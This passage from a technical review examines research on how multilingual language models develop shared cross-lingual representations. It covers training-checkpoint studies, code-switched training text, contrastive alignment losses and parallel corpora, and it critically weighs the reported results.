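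1. They kept the middle block of that checkpoint.
2. They replaced its bottom and top blocks with those of the final model.
3. They ran the translation test on this hybrid without any further training.
4. They compared its score with those of the original checkpoint and the final model.

The hybrid whose middle block came from halfway through the run reached 90% of the final accuracy, getting about 29% of the words right. Only that block came from an earlier checkpoint, so it must have been nearly finished by then. With a middle block from 25 billion tokens, the hybrid reached 98%. From about 10 billion tokens onwards, the hybrids beat the unmodified checkpoints by up to 30% of the final accuracy, or nearly ten points. The middle block therefore developed ahead of the model as a whole.

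Other combinations suggest that the bottom block limited the model's performance. During the first half of training, combining the final bottom and middle blocks with an old top block worked about as well as the first kind of hybrid. Combining only the final middle block with old bottom and top blocks brought no improvement.

The method shows when the middle block became compatible with the finished model. An earlier middle block might already have represented meanings in an orientation that the final top block could not use, in which case sharing began earlier than the hybrid results indicate. Körner and colleagues also did not compare hidden states directly. The finished model itself came from a relatively short training run. For comparison, EuroLLM's 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 4 trillion tokens that included parallel data, scored 61.1% on the same test.

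### Longer training runs

The nine-language run ends before EuroLLM's first available checkpoint, which comes at about 48 billion tokens. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, applied patching to 26 checkpoints of the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM. In one example, they averaged the model's states for "mill" from prompts that translate the word from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. They then asked the model to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, replaced that word's state with the average from the tenth layer onwards, and checked whether the answer became "moulin", French for "mill". Their main experiments averaged over up to 42 language pairs.

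Averaging is a strict test of alignment because an average over many languages keeps its meaning only if their states already roughly coincide, without a rotation. In the four-word example, the average of "dog" at (3, 1) and "koira" at (−1, 3) is (1, 2), which is closer in angle to "cat" than to either word for dog.

For most language pairs, from early checkpoints onwards, patching in a state averaged over other languages produced the intended word at least as often as the model translated it unaided. When the answer was in Chinese or Russian, these averages worked at least as well as states from English prompts. Körner and colleagues infer that separate representations for each language did not strongly precede the shared ones.

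Some gains come from resolving ambiguous words rather than from better translation. For example, the French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and the average across languages steered the model from "avocado" to "attorney" because few other languages use one word for both.

These results show sharing in a model that had translations throughout training. During the last tenth of the run, EuroLLM's developers replaced parallel data centred on English with translations among many languages. Word translation improved, especially for Estonian, Finnish, Polish and Russian, and Körner and colleagues attribute this to the new translations. But the share of high-quality text, such as Wikipedia and books, also rose from 9% to 34.4% at that point, so the cause is uncertain.

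OLMo 2 is closer to the unaligned case because its English corpus contains other languages mostly by accident. In its 7-billion-parameter model, patching in states averaged over other languages also worked, and worked better as training went on. States from English prompts were generally more effective, particularly early in training. Apertus, which covers 1,811 languages, passed the test at its first public checkpoint, but that checkpoint came after 210 billion tokens, too late to show how the sharing developed.

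### Neurons that come to serve several languages

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, found more evidence of an initial separation between languages. They studied two BLOOM models, with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters, and a model of their own with 257 million, trained on 16 languages. For each language and each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they identified the 500 neurons whose activity best predicted whether a sentence contained the concept.

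In the smaller BLOOM model, any two languages shared about a sixth of their 500 selected neurons by the end of training. The 500 came from a pool of roughly 100,000, so chance alone would give an overlap of about half a percent. The overlap was mostly in layers 10 to 17 of 24, and most of the increase came before step 100,000 of 400,000. The test sentences were machine translations of English ones, which may make the languages look more similar than they are in ordinary text.

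The researchers also set the "earthquake" neurons they had found with Spanish sentences to their typical values and let the model write freely. At step 10,000, it mostly wrote in Spanish about earthquakes. At step 400,000, it still wrote about earthquakes but mostly in English, so the neurons still represented the topic but were no longer tied to Spanish. Neurons found with Swahili sentences never led the model to write much Swahili, which suggests that languages with more training text dominate the shared representation.

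Riemenschneider and Frank see this sharing as compression under limited capacity, but comparisons between model sizes don't support that explanation well. Holmström and colleagues found that one of their sharing scores rose from 0.13 to 0.79 between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in the BLOOM model with 1.1 billion parameters, but never exceeded 0.26 in the 560-million-parameter model. If limited capacity drove sharing, the smaller model should have scored higher. Size alone doesn't determine the score either, since a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.92.

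The two studies reach different conclusions about the smallest BLOOM model partly because they measure different things. Two languages can share a sixth of their most selective neurons while most of the hidden state still separates the languages. Holmström and colleagues call the change in the larger model abrupt, but BLOOM's checkpoints are too far apart to distinguish a sudden jump from a steady rise over tens of thousands of steps.

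Other studies of training checkpoints also find that sharing grows. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined the components that make verbs agree with their subjects in a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model. Between steps 1,000 and 300,000, these components tended to become more similar across languages, although the similarity levelled off early for some language pairs. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a related change from features that respond to particular tokens to features that work across languages.

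### How a second language changes English

If the middle layers hold meanings shared across languages, training on another language could change how a model represents English. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested this with 40 models of 310 million parameters each, comparing English-only models with bilingual ones that also learned Bulgarian, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Indonesian, Persian or Ukrainian.

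They fitted a rotation between each pair of models using 3,000 common English words, then tested it on 1,000 other English concepts. For each concept, they measured its position along 50 contrasts, such as white to red. "Wedding dress" might lie closer to red in a model that also learned Chinese. Two English-only models with different random starting weights also disagree about such positions, so the researchers subtracted this ordinary variation:

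ΔD = D(English-only, bilingual) − D(English-only, English-only with another start),

where D is the average difference in position.

The extra difference was only 0.014 in the input token vectors but 0.386 in the hidden states, where it peaked in the middle layers. The models therefore seem to represent English similarly at the input and to diverge in the hidden states.

The ordinary variation puts these figures in proportion. The table gives the median extra difference in hidden states across the eight languages:

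| What the two models have in common | Extra difference | Ordinary variation | Extra as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English, same documents | 0.16 | 2.26 | 7% |
| Amount of English, different documents | 0.18 | 2.26 | 8% |
| Total training steps, same documents | 0.53 | 3.20 | 17% |
| Total training steps, different documents | 0.32 | 3.20 | 10% |

The largest difference comes from comparing a bilingual model with an English-only model trained on twice as much English, so the difference partly reflects the amount of English. With equal amounts of English, the extra difference is no larger than the typical spread among pairs of English-only runs (a standard deviation of 0.18).

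The contrast between the input and the deeper layers is also weaker than it first appears. The extra difference of 0.014 in the token vectors is about a tenth of their ordinary variation (0.11 to 0.15), a similar proportion to that in the hidden states. On another measure, which compares each concept's nearest neighbours, the extra difference is larger in the token vectors (0.029) than in the hidden states (0.015). However, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the peak in the middle layers remained after they gave all vectors the same length, so scale alone does not explain it.

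The study is therefore modest evidence that a second language changes how a model represents English, mostly in the layers that other studies describe as shared. Representations of physical terms, such as body parts, changed at least as much as those of culturally loaded concepts. Competition between the languages for the same parameters could also cause such changes, so the study does not show that the languages share meanings. Mukherjee and colleagues do not determine the mechanism, and they trained only one model for each bilingual condition.

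### Which part of the text causes the sharing

The training data of all these models probably included some translations. Körner and colleagues estimated how much of their nine-language corpus was translated by splitting samples of the text into sentences and converting them into vectors with a multilingual sentence model. They counted two sentences as translations if their vectors were much closer to each other than to their other near neighbours. The rate ranged from 0.24% for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61% for English and Spanish. These rates are not comparable with the 0.3% reported by Shao and colleagues, who counted whole documents that contain translations. Körner and colleagues' method can also match sentences from unrelated pages, so it probably picks up scattered translations and stock phrases such as copyright notices.

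The rate of translated text stayed almost constant during training, including when the model first translated words with no tokens in common, at 11 billion tokens. A single run can't show whether the model needed to see a certain total amount of translated text by then or needed none at all.

Körner and colleagues ran a more specific test using counts for individual words. They recorded how often each word and its translation occurred within 150 characters of each other, and how often each occurred overall. They used these counts to predict when the model first translated the word correctly. All the counts together explained only 8.7% of the variation, of which co-occurrence accounted for about 3 percentage points. The model therefore probably didn't learn most words by seeing them beside their translations. But word counts cannot rule out the tie-breaker account, in which most words would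 not need pairs of their own.

Experiments that vary the data are better suited to the question, but most have compared only finished models. Leino and Tiedemann are an exception, and they found that the model with the most translation pairs led only early in training. A more direct test would repeat the nine-language run with all translations removed from the text, including those on separate pages, and save the same checkpoints. If that model also began to translate words with no common tokens at around 11 billion tokens, incidental translations were not necessary.

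## Training text that mixes languages

Even a corpus without translations would contain pages on which writers switch languages. Mixed text gives a model a weaker cue about which words correspond than a full translation does, but a stronger one than separate English and Finnish pages. In "The koira slept all day", the Finnish word for "dog" appears with no English version before it, so the model can't predict "koira" by looking up its translation. But the next word is English, and to predict "slept", the later layers need much the same information from the state at "koira" as they usually get from the state at "dog".

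A model trained on translation pairs can keep the two languages' states in different orientations and rotate one as it copies. That is harder when a Finnish word replaces an English one in an English sentence, because the model has to use the Finnish word's state directly when it processes the surrounding English words. The model could still learn special rules for Finnish words in English sentences, so mixing encourages aligned states but doesn't guarantee them.

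### Mixing by writers and by programs

*Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how writers mix Chinese and English in two web corpora. One English worksheet asks pupils to classify household objects that it names only in Chinese, such as 镜子 ("mirror"). An exercise about Chinese festivals switches to Chinese for a whole sentence to explain the purpose of the question. Wang and colleagues call these cases replacement. In annotation, the writer adds a translation in parentheses, as in "Burning Firecrackers (放鞭炮)", so the text contains a short translation pair.

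Only 0.4% of the English documents contained Chinese, but about half of the Chinese documents contained English. Much of this English was names and technical terms, such as "Microsoft", so the mixing that occurs naturally in Chinese text overlaps heavily with anchor tokens.

Synthetic mixing is denser and more regular. In a word-level example from Rooryck and colleagues, "Rondo is a dorp in de VS staat Arkansas", Dutch replaces part of an English sentence about a town. In a sentence-level example, "Landaff is a district in Wales" stays in English and the next sentence, saying that Roald Dahl was born there, is in Chinese.

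To measure the effect of naturally mixed text, Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 60 billion English tokens and 600 million Chinese ones. For one model, they replaced every mixed document with an unmixed one from the same source. They trained a control model on both the mixed documents and their replacements. The model without mixed documents had higher perplexity on Chinese Wikipedia than the control (66.0 vs. 40.5) and lower average accuracy on two Chinese tests (32.8% vs. 37.9%). It also had a lower MEXA score (0.43 vs. 0.66), which measures how well translations match inside the model.

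The filter began by selecting documents that contain both scripts, so it probably removed nearly all Latin letters from the Chinese text. Chinese Wikipedia contains many names in Latin letters, and perplexity may have risen partly because the model had rarely seen such names in Chinese text. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of losing mixed text and anchor tokens.

### The claim about 20 times as much Chinese text

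Wang and colleagues created sentence-level mixing by machine-translating randomly chosen sentences. For word-level mixing, they had GPT-4o-mini write mixed sentences from pairs of translations, including 6,906 English–Chinese pairs. They then trained a small language model to produce similar text from a sentence in one language.

Adding English to the Chinese documents raised average accuracy on the two Chinese tests from 36.9% to 40.0% at 300 million new English tokens, but accuracy fell when the program altered more than 60% of the sentences. Adding Chinese to the English documents worked better, with a gain of about ten points at 2 billion new Chinese tokens. This method increases the amount of text in Chinese, the scarce language, instead of replacing some of it with English.

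The table compares synthetic mixing in English documents with ordinary Chinese documents. The average covers 12 Chinese tests, including four sets of exam questions and a science test translated from English.

| Chinese text added | New Chinese tokens | Perplexity | Average accuracy | Exam questions | Translated science test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.2 | 41.4% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| Ordinary documents | 2 billion | 29.0 | 43.0% | 31.0% | 45.0% |
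| Words swapped into English text | 100 million | 38.5 | 43.1% | 30.8% | 46.5% |
| Words swapped into English text | 2 billion | 35.0 | 44.9% | 31.5% | 54.1% |
| Words and sentences swapped in, half each | 2 billion | 34.1 | 45.7% | 31.7% | 56.8% |

The claim that synthetic mixing outperforms 20 times as much monolingual data rests on 43.1% against 43.0%, which is effectively a tie. The monolingual data lowered perplexity by 12.2 points, compared with 2.7 for synthetic mixing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest further training on monolingual text to address it.

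The comparison holds the model and the number of training steps fixed, so the extra Chinese did not come with extra training. However, it counts only the Chinese tokens, and the 100 million swapped tokens were spread over 12 billion tokens of English documents. The synthetic text also contains knowledge from models that could already translate, and it covers the subjects of the English corpus. The monolingual documents, on the other hand, contain natural language mixing, which should make them a stronger baseline.

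The comparison at equal size, with 2 billion new Chinese tokens for each model, is more convincing. Mixing helps mostly on tests such as the translated science questions, and its advantage almost disappears on the exam questions. This suggests that the model trained on mixed text uses skills or knowledge from English, although it may also benefit from the tests' English origin. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on natural language inference in English only. Both scored about 80% in English, but in Chinese the model trained on mixed text scored 70.8% and the other scored 67.3%. Because the models did equally well in English, this is good evidence that the skill transferred.

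Wang and colleagues again compared synthetic mixing with 20 times as much ordinary text, this time in an experiment with several languages at once. Average accuracy in Romanian was 34.0% with synthetic mixing and 33.8% with ordinary text. In Bengali it was 29.0% and 29.6%, respectively. Guessing scores about 25% on these tests, so the Bengali result provides little evidence.

### Alignment that lasted through monolingual training

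Rooryck and colleagues worked at a much smaller scale under the rules of BabyLM, a competition that limits training text to 100 million words. Their models have about 98 million parameters and were trained on equal shares of English, Dutch and Chinese. For the mixed corpus, they left a third of the text monolingual, mixed a third at the word level and mixed the rest at the sentence level. They trained some models on shuffled text and others on a curriculum that went from word-level mixing to sentence-level mixing to monolingual documents. This order comes from *Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs* (2024), which applied it to language models already trained mostly on English.

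They measured P@1 on 997 translated sentences in the upper half of the layers and averaged it over eight training runs per condition:

| Training text | English–Dutch | English–Chinese | BabyLM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual, shuffled | 78.5% | 5.4% | 46.44 |
| Monolingual, in curriculum order | 79.0% | 5.5% | 46.36 |
| Mixed, shuffled | 88.8% | 65.5% | 46.55 |
| Mixed, in curriculum order | 87.5% | 61.4% | 46.72 |
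| Word-level mixing only | 85.5% | 48.1% | 46.59 |
| Sentence-level mixing only | 86.1% | 46.6% | 46.70 |
| Documents followed by their translations | 86.0% | 25.3% | 46.56 |
| Random foreign words inserted | 76.2% | 4.2% | 46.08 |

Mixing raised the English–Chinese score more than tenfold. Swapping in random foreign words had no such effect, so the swapped words have to fit the meaning of the sentence. Applying either kind of mixing alone to a third of the documents aligned English and Chinese better than adding translations after a third of the documents. This fits the idea that a translated document lets a model look up the answer without merging the languages. But different language models wrote the mixed text and the translations, so differences in style or quality may have contributed.

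Under the curriculum, P@1 rose during both mixing stages and held steady through the final stage, in which each document was in one language. But Qorib and colleagues' model, which was trained on sentence pairs early on, later lost its ability to translate. One likely reason for the difference is that the curriculum's final stage still contained all three languages in equal amounts, whereas the other model's later text was nearly all English.

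Models trained on unaligned text without mixing already matched sentences roughly to their Chinese translations. The correct translation had a median rank of 105 among the 997 candidates, compared with about 499 by chance. Mixing made the match exact for most sentences. It also improved the match for words that the program had never swapped, by about 70% as much as for the swapped words.

The gain on tasks was tiny. With the curriculum, the mixed corpus scored 0.36 points higher than the monolingual one, a statistically significant difference, but its lead over shuffled monolingual text was not significant. The mixed corpus did no better on a test of factual knowledge, scoring 20.3% against 21.1% for monolingual text in curriculum order.

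### Gains for Dutch and losses for Chinese

Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn (2026), in *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training*, reached a different result for Chinese with nearly the same architecture and corpus size. They trained separate English–Dutch and English–Chinese models on text in which a program swapped about 10% of the words, using dictionaries they had extracted from translated film subtitles. In two of the four versions, mixing declined during training, and in two it affected only nouns, verbs and adjectives.

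For English–Dutch, P@1 rose from 13.9% to between 17.2% and 30.5%, and the simplest version, with random words and a constant rate, did best. For English–Chinese, it fell from 5.6% to between 2.6% and 2.8% (chance is 0.1%). The cosine similarity of English–Chinese translations rose in some cases, but so did that of unrelated pairs, so P@1 did not improve. Accuracy on a Chinese grammar test dropped from 76% to about 55%, where guessing scores 50%. In the best version for Dutch, the average over seven fine-tuned tasks rose by 5.2 points, but 4.6 of those came from one topic classification test.

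Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn suggest that the greater distance between English and Chinese or errors in the dictionary caused the losses, but they tested neither explanation. Distance alone is an unlikely cause, because mixing did not harm Chinese grammar in Rooryck and colleagues' models, which scored 75% to 77% on a similar test with or without mixing.

Their P@1 figures are not directly comparable either, because they averaged input token vectors instead of hidden states from deeper layers. Rooryck and colleagues found that mixing barely changed word representations at the input and changed them most in the early layers above it, so a measurement at the input could miss most of the alignment. This would not explain the loss of grammar, which suggests a problem with the training text itself.

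### Why the studies disagree

The method a program uses to mix languages may matter more than the mixing itself. A dictionary ignores context, so it may give "bank" the same translation in a sentence about money and in one about a river. For languages with different scripts, dictionary swaps failed for English and Chinese here and brought a CLeq of at most 2.2% for English and Arabic in Gaber and colleagues' work. Language models wrote the mixed text in both studies that found large gains for English and Chinese. No study has compared the two methods on the same language pair with the same measure, so this explanation is untested.

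Natural mixing is a weaker signal because much of it contains no equivalent words in matching contexts. For example, an article that quotes a French song doesn't show which English words the French ones correspond to. This may be why natural mixed documents restored so little translation ability in Shao and colleagues' models. Wang and colleagues found a large effect of natural mixing, but their corpus had 100 English tokens for every Chinese one, and the two languages use different scripts. Shao and colleagues used equal amounts of languages that share an alphabet. Neither study varied the balance or the script, and nobody has compared equal amounts of natural and synthetic mixing.

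Rooryck and colleagues tested the role of script, but with only three languages. Within the same models, mixing raised P@1 by 8.5 to 10.3 points for English and Dutch, and by 56 to 60 points for English and Chinese. Shared tokens had apparently already given Dutch most of the benefit. Script cannot explain the failures in Chinese and Arabic, because mixing has the most to add in those cases.

Mixing languages in too much of the training text can hurt a model. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (Zeng, Feng and Frank, 2026) found that models trained on 100 million words of English and a second language did about equally well on grammar and word meaning whether the languages were separate or mixed. However, mixing raised perplexity on Chinese from 6.0 to 16.6 for word-level switches and 23.9 for sentence-level ones. Every training dialogue in the mixed conditions contained both languages, so the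 models had no dialogues entirely in Chinese to learn from. Wang and colleagues saw a similar decline in performance when they altered most of their Chinese sentences. A final monolingual stage, like that of Rooryck and colleagues, may avoid this problem. Gaber and colleagues also ended their training without mixing, but no share of mixed text they tried produced a clear gain for Arabic, so the lack of such a stage can't explain their result.

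The effect of corpus size is largely untested for natural languages. The corpora range from 100 million words to about 120 billion tokens, but they also differ in almost everything else. In Doshi and colleagues' artificial languages, a lower rate of mixing required a proportionally larger corpus, so 10% of words in a small corpus may be too few.

Finally, the studies measure different outcomes. Some found that mixing made states more similar and improved the transfer of skills, whereas Gaber and colleagues measured the recall of invented facts, which they kept out of the mixed documents. Excluding the facts does not by itself prevent transfer, because the same method worked in a model trained on two copies of English. In that model, matching tokens also had similar input vectors, with an average cosine of 0.69, compared with 0.01 without mixing. Rooryck and colleagues found alignment mainly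 in deeper layers. If a model starts to retrieve a fact from a name's vectors in its early layers, alignment in deeper layers may come too late, but no study has tested this.

Replacing the names of entities with their names in other languages may help more. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) examined a multilingual masked model further trained on text altered in this way. The model gave more consistent factual answers across languages than the original version. Consistency is a weaker result than transfer, since a model can give the same wrong answer in every language. This model had also already learned from all those languages before the further training.

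## Training objectives and large corpora built from translations

A model trained on text that mixes languages can still learn to connect them only through next-token prediction. Some researchers have added loss terms that reward a model for treating translations alike. Others have built whole corpora by translating the same documents into dozens of languages.

### Filling gaps with the help of a translation

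Lample and Conneau's translation language modeling trains a model to fill gaps in both a sentence and its translation. If the input is "The ___ is asleep. Koira nukkuu.", the model can use the Finnish word "koira" (dog) to predict the missing English word. Position numbering restarts at the second sentence, which makes it easier to match words in similar places. Because both sentences have gaps, the model learns to predict words in each language using the other, unlike a left-to-right model that always sees English first.

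Lample and Conneau pretrained one model on Wikipedia text in 15 languages. They pretrained a second model by alternating this text with translation pairs, many from UN documents and film subtitles. They then fine-tuned both models on natural language inference in English and tested them in all 15 languages. Average accuracy was 71.5% without the pairs and 75.1% with them.

Accuracy in English also rose, from 83.2% to 85.0%, so part of that gain has little to do with transfer. In the other 14 languages it rose from 70.7% to 74.4%, so the gap to English shrank only from 12.5 to 10.6 points. The model trained with translations also saw additional text, and the comparison includes no model trained on the same sentences unpaired. An earlier system trained on 223 million translated sentences averaged 70.2%, which is lower than even the model without translations.

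Later researchers tested whether stronger models still needed parallel data. Kale, Siddhant and colleagues (2021), in *nmT5*, added translation tasks to the pretraining of Google's multilingual model mT5. This improved results, but the gains shrank as the models grew. Larger models still benefited when fine-tuned on few labelled examples. Reid and Artetxe (2023), in *On the Role of Parallel Data in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, continued pretraining on synthetic pairs from an unsupervised translation system, which learns from monolingual text. These pairs helped, though less than real translations. Unaligned text therefore seems able to provide some of the benefit of parallel data.

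### Pulling translations together

Contrastive alignment acts on the representations directly. For each sentence i, called the anchor, the loss compares its vector with that of its translation p and with those of other sentences in the same batch:

Lᵢ = −ln [ exp(s(i, p)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ].

Here s is the cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the translation and all the wrong candidates. Lowering the temperature τ, a small positive number, puts more weight on the wrong candidates closest to the anchor. Without the wrong candidates, a model could minimise the loss by giving every sentence the same vector.

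The four-word example shows how this differs from next-token prediction. With "dog" as the anchor and τ = 0.1, the loss depends on these cosines:

| Finnish word | Cosine with "dog" | Cosine after undoing the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| koira (dog) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| kissa (cat) | −0.45 | 0.89 |
| leipä (bread) | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| vene (boat) | 0.57 | −0.82 |
| **Loss** | **5.70** | **0.30** |

A model can predict text equally well with either arrangement, but the contrastive loss is much lower for the second. The remaining loss of 0.30 comes almost entirely from "kissa" (Finnish for "cat"), so training would keep pushing that word away from "dog", although the two should be fairly close. If the wrong candidates include English words, "koira" also has to be closer to "dog" than "cat" is, which is the requirement for strong alignment.

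### Aligning the words before pretraining

Most researchers applied such losses during or after pretraining, but Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied one before it in *PREALIGN*. They used GPT-4 to translate every English word that occurred more than 20 times in their corpus. They then trained a new model for about 500 steps to give each word and its translations similar vectors at every layer, while also doing some ordinary language modeling. After that, they pretrained the model normally for about 24,000 steps.

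To keep the alignment from fading, they also replaced 5% of the input words with translations during pretraining, but left the prediction targets unchanged. For example, after "He plays the", the model still has to predict "piano". It then receives the German "Klavier" in place of "piano" and has to predict "well".

They first tested the method on English and a copy of English that shared no tokens with the original. They trained a model with about 150 million parameters on 10 billion English tokens and 100 million tokens of the copy. To test knowledge transfer, they added invented facts to the English text only, then had the model pick the true statement from four options written in the copy.

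| Training | Perplexity on the copy | Inference in the copy | English facts in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text in both | 21.6 | 74.9% | 26.5% |
| Word replacement only | 19.7 | 76.1% | 30.2% |
| Contrastive loss during pretraining | 22.1 | 74.3% | 26.5% |
| Contrastive loss after pretraining | 19.7 | 75.5% | 28.4% |
| Contrastive loss before pretraining | 17.1 | 77.8% | 85.7% |
| Contrastive loss before, plus word replacement | 16.5 | 79.3% | 90.3% |

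Guessing gives 25% on the facts, so only early alignment made them available in the copy. (One passage in the paper gives 64.6% where its tables have 90.3%, but both are far above the other methods' scores.) The loss failed during pretraining, which matches the null result Gaber and colleagues got by aligning activations. The first row again shows that inference skills can transfer between copies when facts do not.

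Much of the alignment lasted. The similarity between the vectors of matching words started near its maximum and fell early in pretraining, but it stayed well above the ordinary model's. Without any word replacement to maintain the alignment, the model still answered 85.7% of the fact questions correctly. Gaber and colleagues also found that matching vectors drifted apart after starting out identical, but most of the transfer remained. However, 10 billion tokens is a short run, and neither result shows whether the alignment would survive trillions.

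Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Chinese, German, Arabic and Russian, using 100 million tokens of each. These are the averages over the four languages:

| Parameters | English facts, ordinary training | English facts, aligned first | Inference, ordinary training | Inference, aligned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 26.1% | 54.4% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| 400 million | 37.8% | 64.7% | 62.9% | 68.3% |
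| 1.3 billion | 46.8% | 72.6% | 68.4% | 71.6% |

The advantage on facts barely shrank as the models grew, from 28 points to 26. The ordinary models also improved with size, but these figures are raw accuracies, not normalised scores like CLeq. At 1.3 billion parameters, early alignment made English slightly worse, with a perplexity of 16.1 instead of 15.8.

The alignment probably worked so well on facts partly because the list of translated words included names. If a model retrieves a fact from the vectors of a name, matching those vectors before the model learns any facts should help most. The list need not be complete, since aligning only the most frequent quarter of the words gave 80.2% in the experiment with the copy. But the list came from a model that could already translate, so this is strong evidence for the value of equivalence but does not show what unaligned text can do alone.

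### One sentence in four languages

Contrastive training usually pairs English with one other language at a time. Fazili and Goswami (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual Embeddings via Multi-Way Parallel Text Alignment*, instead machine-translated each of about 76,000 English sentences into three of six other languages. They used the resulting parallel text to train existing encoders, which turn text into vectors rather than generate it. Every sentence served as an anchor, and they averaged the loss over its translations.

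The encoder XLM-R's score on matching Hindi sentences to their English translations rose from 9.9 to 89.4 out of 100. Fazili and Goswami then compared two training sets with the same number of translation pairs. One had a sixth of the English sentences, each in four languages, which makes six pairs per sentence. The other had all the English sentences with one translation each. Training on the four-language set gave better results on seven of eight matching tests, including 90.0 against 58.1 on Hindi. It also worked as well as training on all the sentences in four languages, a set six times as large.

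Some of this advantage may come from how the loss works. If a batch contains a fixed number of English sentences, the four-language set supplies more wrong candidates for each anchor, and Howe and Wingate found that contrastive training between two copies worked better with more candidates. The details of the loss did matter. When Fazili and Goswami trained on the full set with only the English sentences as anchors, the Hindi score was 28.8.

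The classification results are weaker evidence of sharing between languages. When models had to identify what a user wants from a voice assistant, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 53.8% in Hindi, but it also rose from 29.5% to 60.7% in English. Most of the gain therefore seems to reflect better sentence vectors in every language. The experiments also include no model trained on unaligned text, so they compare ways of using translations but do not measure what translations add.

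### Better scores without better transfer

A contrastive loss directly optimizes the similarities that researchers use to measure alignment, so higher alignment scores are unsurprising. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* tests whether performance on other tasks also improves. The researchers trained XLM-R on up to 100,000 sentence pairs in each of four language pairs, such as German–English and Japanese–Kazakh. They tried all seven possible combinations of three objectives: a contrastive loss on sentences, a contrastive loss on tokens, and ordinary masked prediction. They then trained each model on part-of-speech tagging and sentence topic classification in English and tested it on both tasks in nine other languages.

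With one exception, the combinations mostly improved sentence matching or left it unchanged, but their effect on topic classification depended on the training method. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, accuracy changed by between −4 and +1 points from the unaligned model's 88%. When they froze the model and trained only a classifier on top, every combination that included the sentence loss raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points from a baseline of 72%. The best of these results, 87%, only about matched full fine-tuning of the unaligned model.

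The exception was the token loss on its own, which lowered topic accuracy in the frozen models by 6 to 20 points. It also made sentence matching much worse. For Kazakh and English, the share of sentences whose translation was among the five nearest candidates fell by 67 points. A collapse in alignment scores can therefore be a useful warning, but small improvements are a poor guide to whether a task will benefit.

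The researchers explain the disconnect by comparing gradients. If g_a is the gradient of the alignment loss and g_t that of the task loss, a small step of size η that improves alignment changes the task loss by about

−η g_a·g_t = −η ‖g_a‖ ‖g_t‖ cos(g_a, g_t).

If the alignment and task gradients are at right angles, a step that improves alignment has almost no effect on the task. For the sentence loss, the cosine with topic classification was between 0.12 and 0.18. At 0.14, a step that improves alignment lowers the classification loss only 14% as much as an equally long step chosen for classification. For part-of-speech tagging, the cosine was between −0.10 and −0.01, so the step would have almost no effect or do slight harm.

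A cosine of 0.14 is small but not accidental, because two random directions in a model with 270 million parameters would have a cosine of almost 0. It also reflects noise from the particular batches of text, so it would be easier to interpret alongside the cosine between two batches of the same task. The study covers one encoder, which had little room to improve because it already matched languages well. Spanish and English sentences had an average similarity of about 0.98 before the extra training.

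Alignment is more useful as an indicator than as a training objective. In Holmström and colleagues' models, which were not trained to raise an alignment score, the best alignment measure predicted transfer well. A loss that raises the score directly can do so without producing the other changes that usually accompany a higher score. PreAlign succeeded on factual knowledge with a similar loss, but it aligned the vectors before the model had learned anything, so all later learning could build on them.

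### A loss on which experts a model uses

Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers*, found a small but consistent benefit in models that generate text. Their models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many alternative sub-networks (experts) and a router selects a few of them for each token. Averaging the router's weights over a sentence gives a profile of the experts that the sentence used. The added loss compares this profile for English and its translation, averaged over a set M of middle layers:

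L = (1/|M|) Σ KL(p̄_English ‖ p̄_translation),

where KL measures how far the second distribution is from the first. The gradient passes only through the translation, which moves the other language towards English.

In the baseline, the models continued pretraining on the non-English half of 200,000 parallel examples. With the added loss, they trained on the same text, and the English half served only to compute the profiles. Across 14 combinations of model and language, the loss raised average benchmark scores in 13 and left one unchanged. The mean gain was 0.9 points and the largest was 2.1. Hidden states for non-English text also became more similar to those for English.

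Because the text is the same, the gain probably comes from the information that two passages are equivalent. But the gain is small, and the averages include a translation test and vary with the choice of benchmarks. Applying a loss to averaged hidden states instead raised scores by 0.2 points in Sinhala and lowered them by 0.5 in Hungarian. Averaging hidden states can cancel out features of individual tokens, which may explain why the profiles worked better.

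### The same talks in 113 languages

Other researchers change the corpus instead of the loss. In *From Unaligned to Aligned*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025) built TED2025, a corpus of volunteers' translations of TED talks. It covers 113 languages, and some sentences are available in as many as 50. They continued pretraining Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) on 5 million tokens of this corpus. For comparison, they trained both models on the same amount of unaligned multilingual text.

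The aligned talks gave better results on every benchmark. On a multilingual knowledge test in well-resourced languages, the original Qwen model had an accuracy of 49.6%, compared with 51.3% after training on unaligned text and 55.8% after training on the talks. P@1 for matching sentences across languages was 12%, 14% and 19%, respectively.

Some of Llama's gains are hard to interpret. On a reasoning test with two answer choices per question, its accuracy in well-resourced languages rose from 34.3% to 57.2%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the original model was probably failing to follow the answer format, and the improvement may have little to do with reasoning across languages.

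The two training sets differ in content as well as alignment. One consists of edited talks for a general audience and the other of text from a separate multilingual collection. Shen and colleagues measured P@1 and CKA on sentences from TED2025 itself, which favors the model trained on such talks. A fairer control would train both models on TED talks but give one of them different talks in each language.

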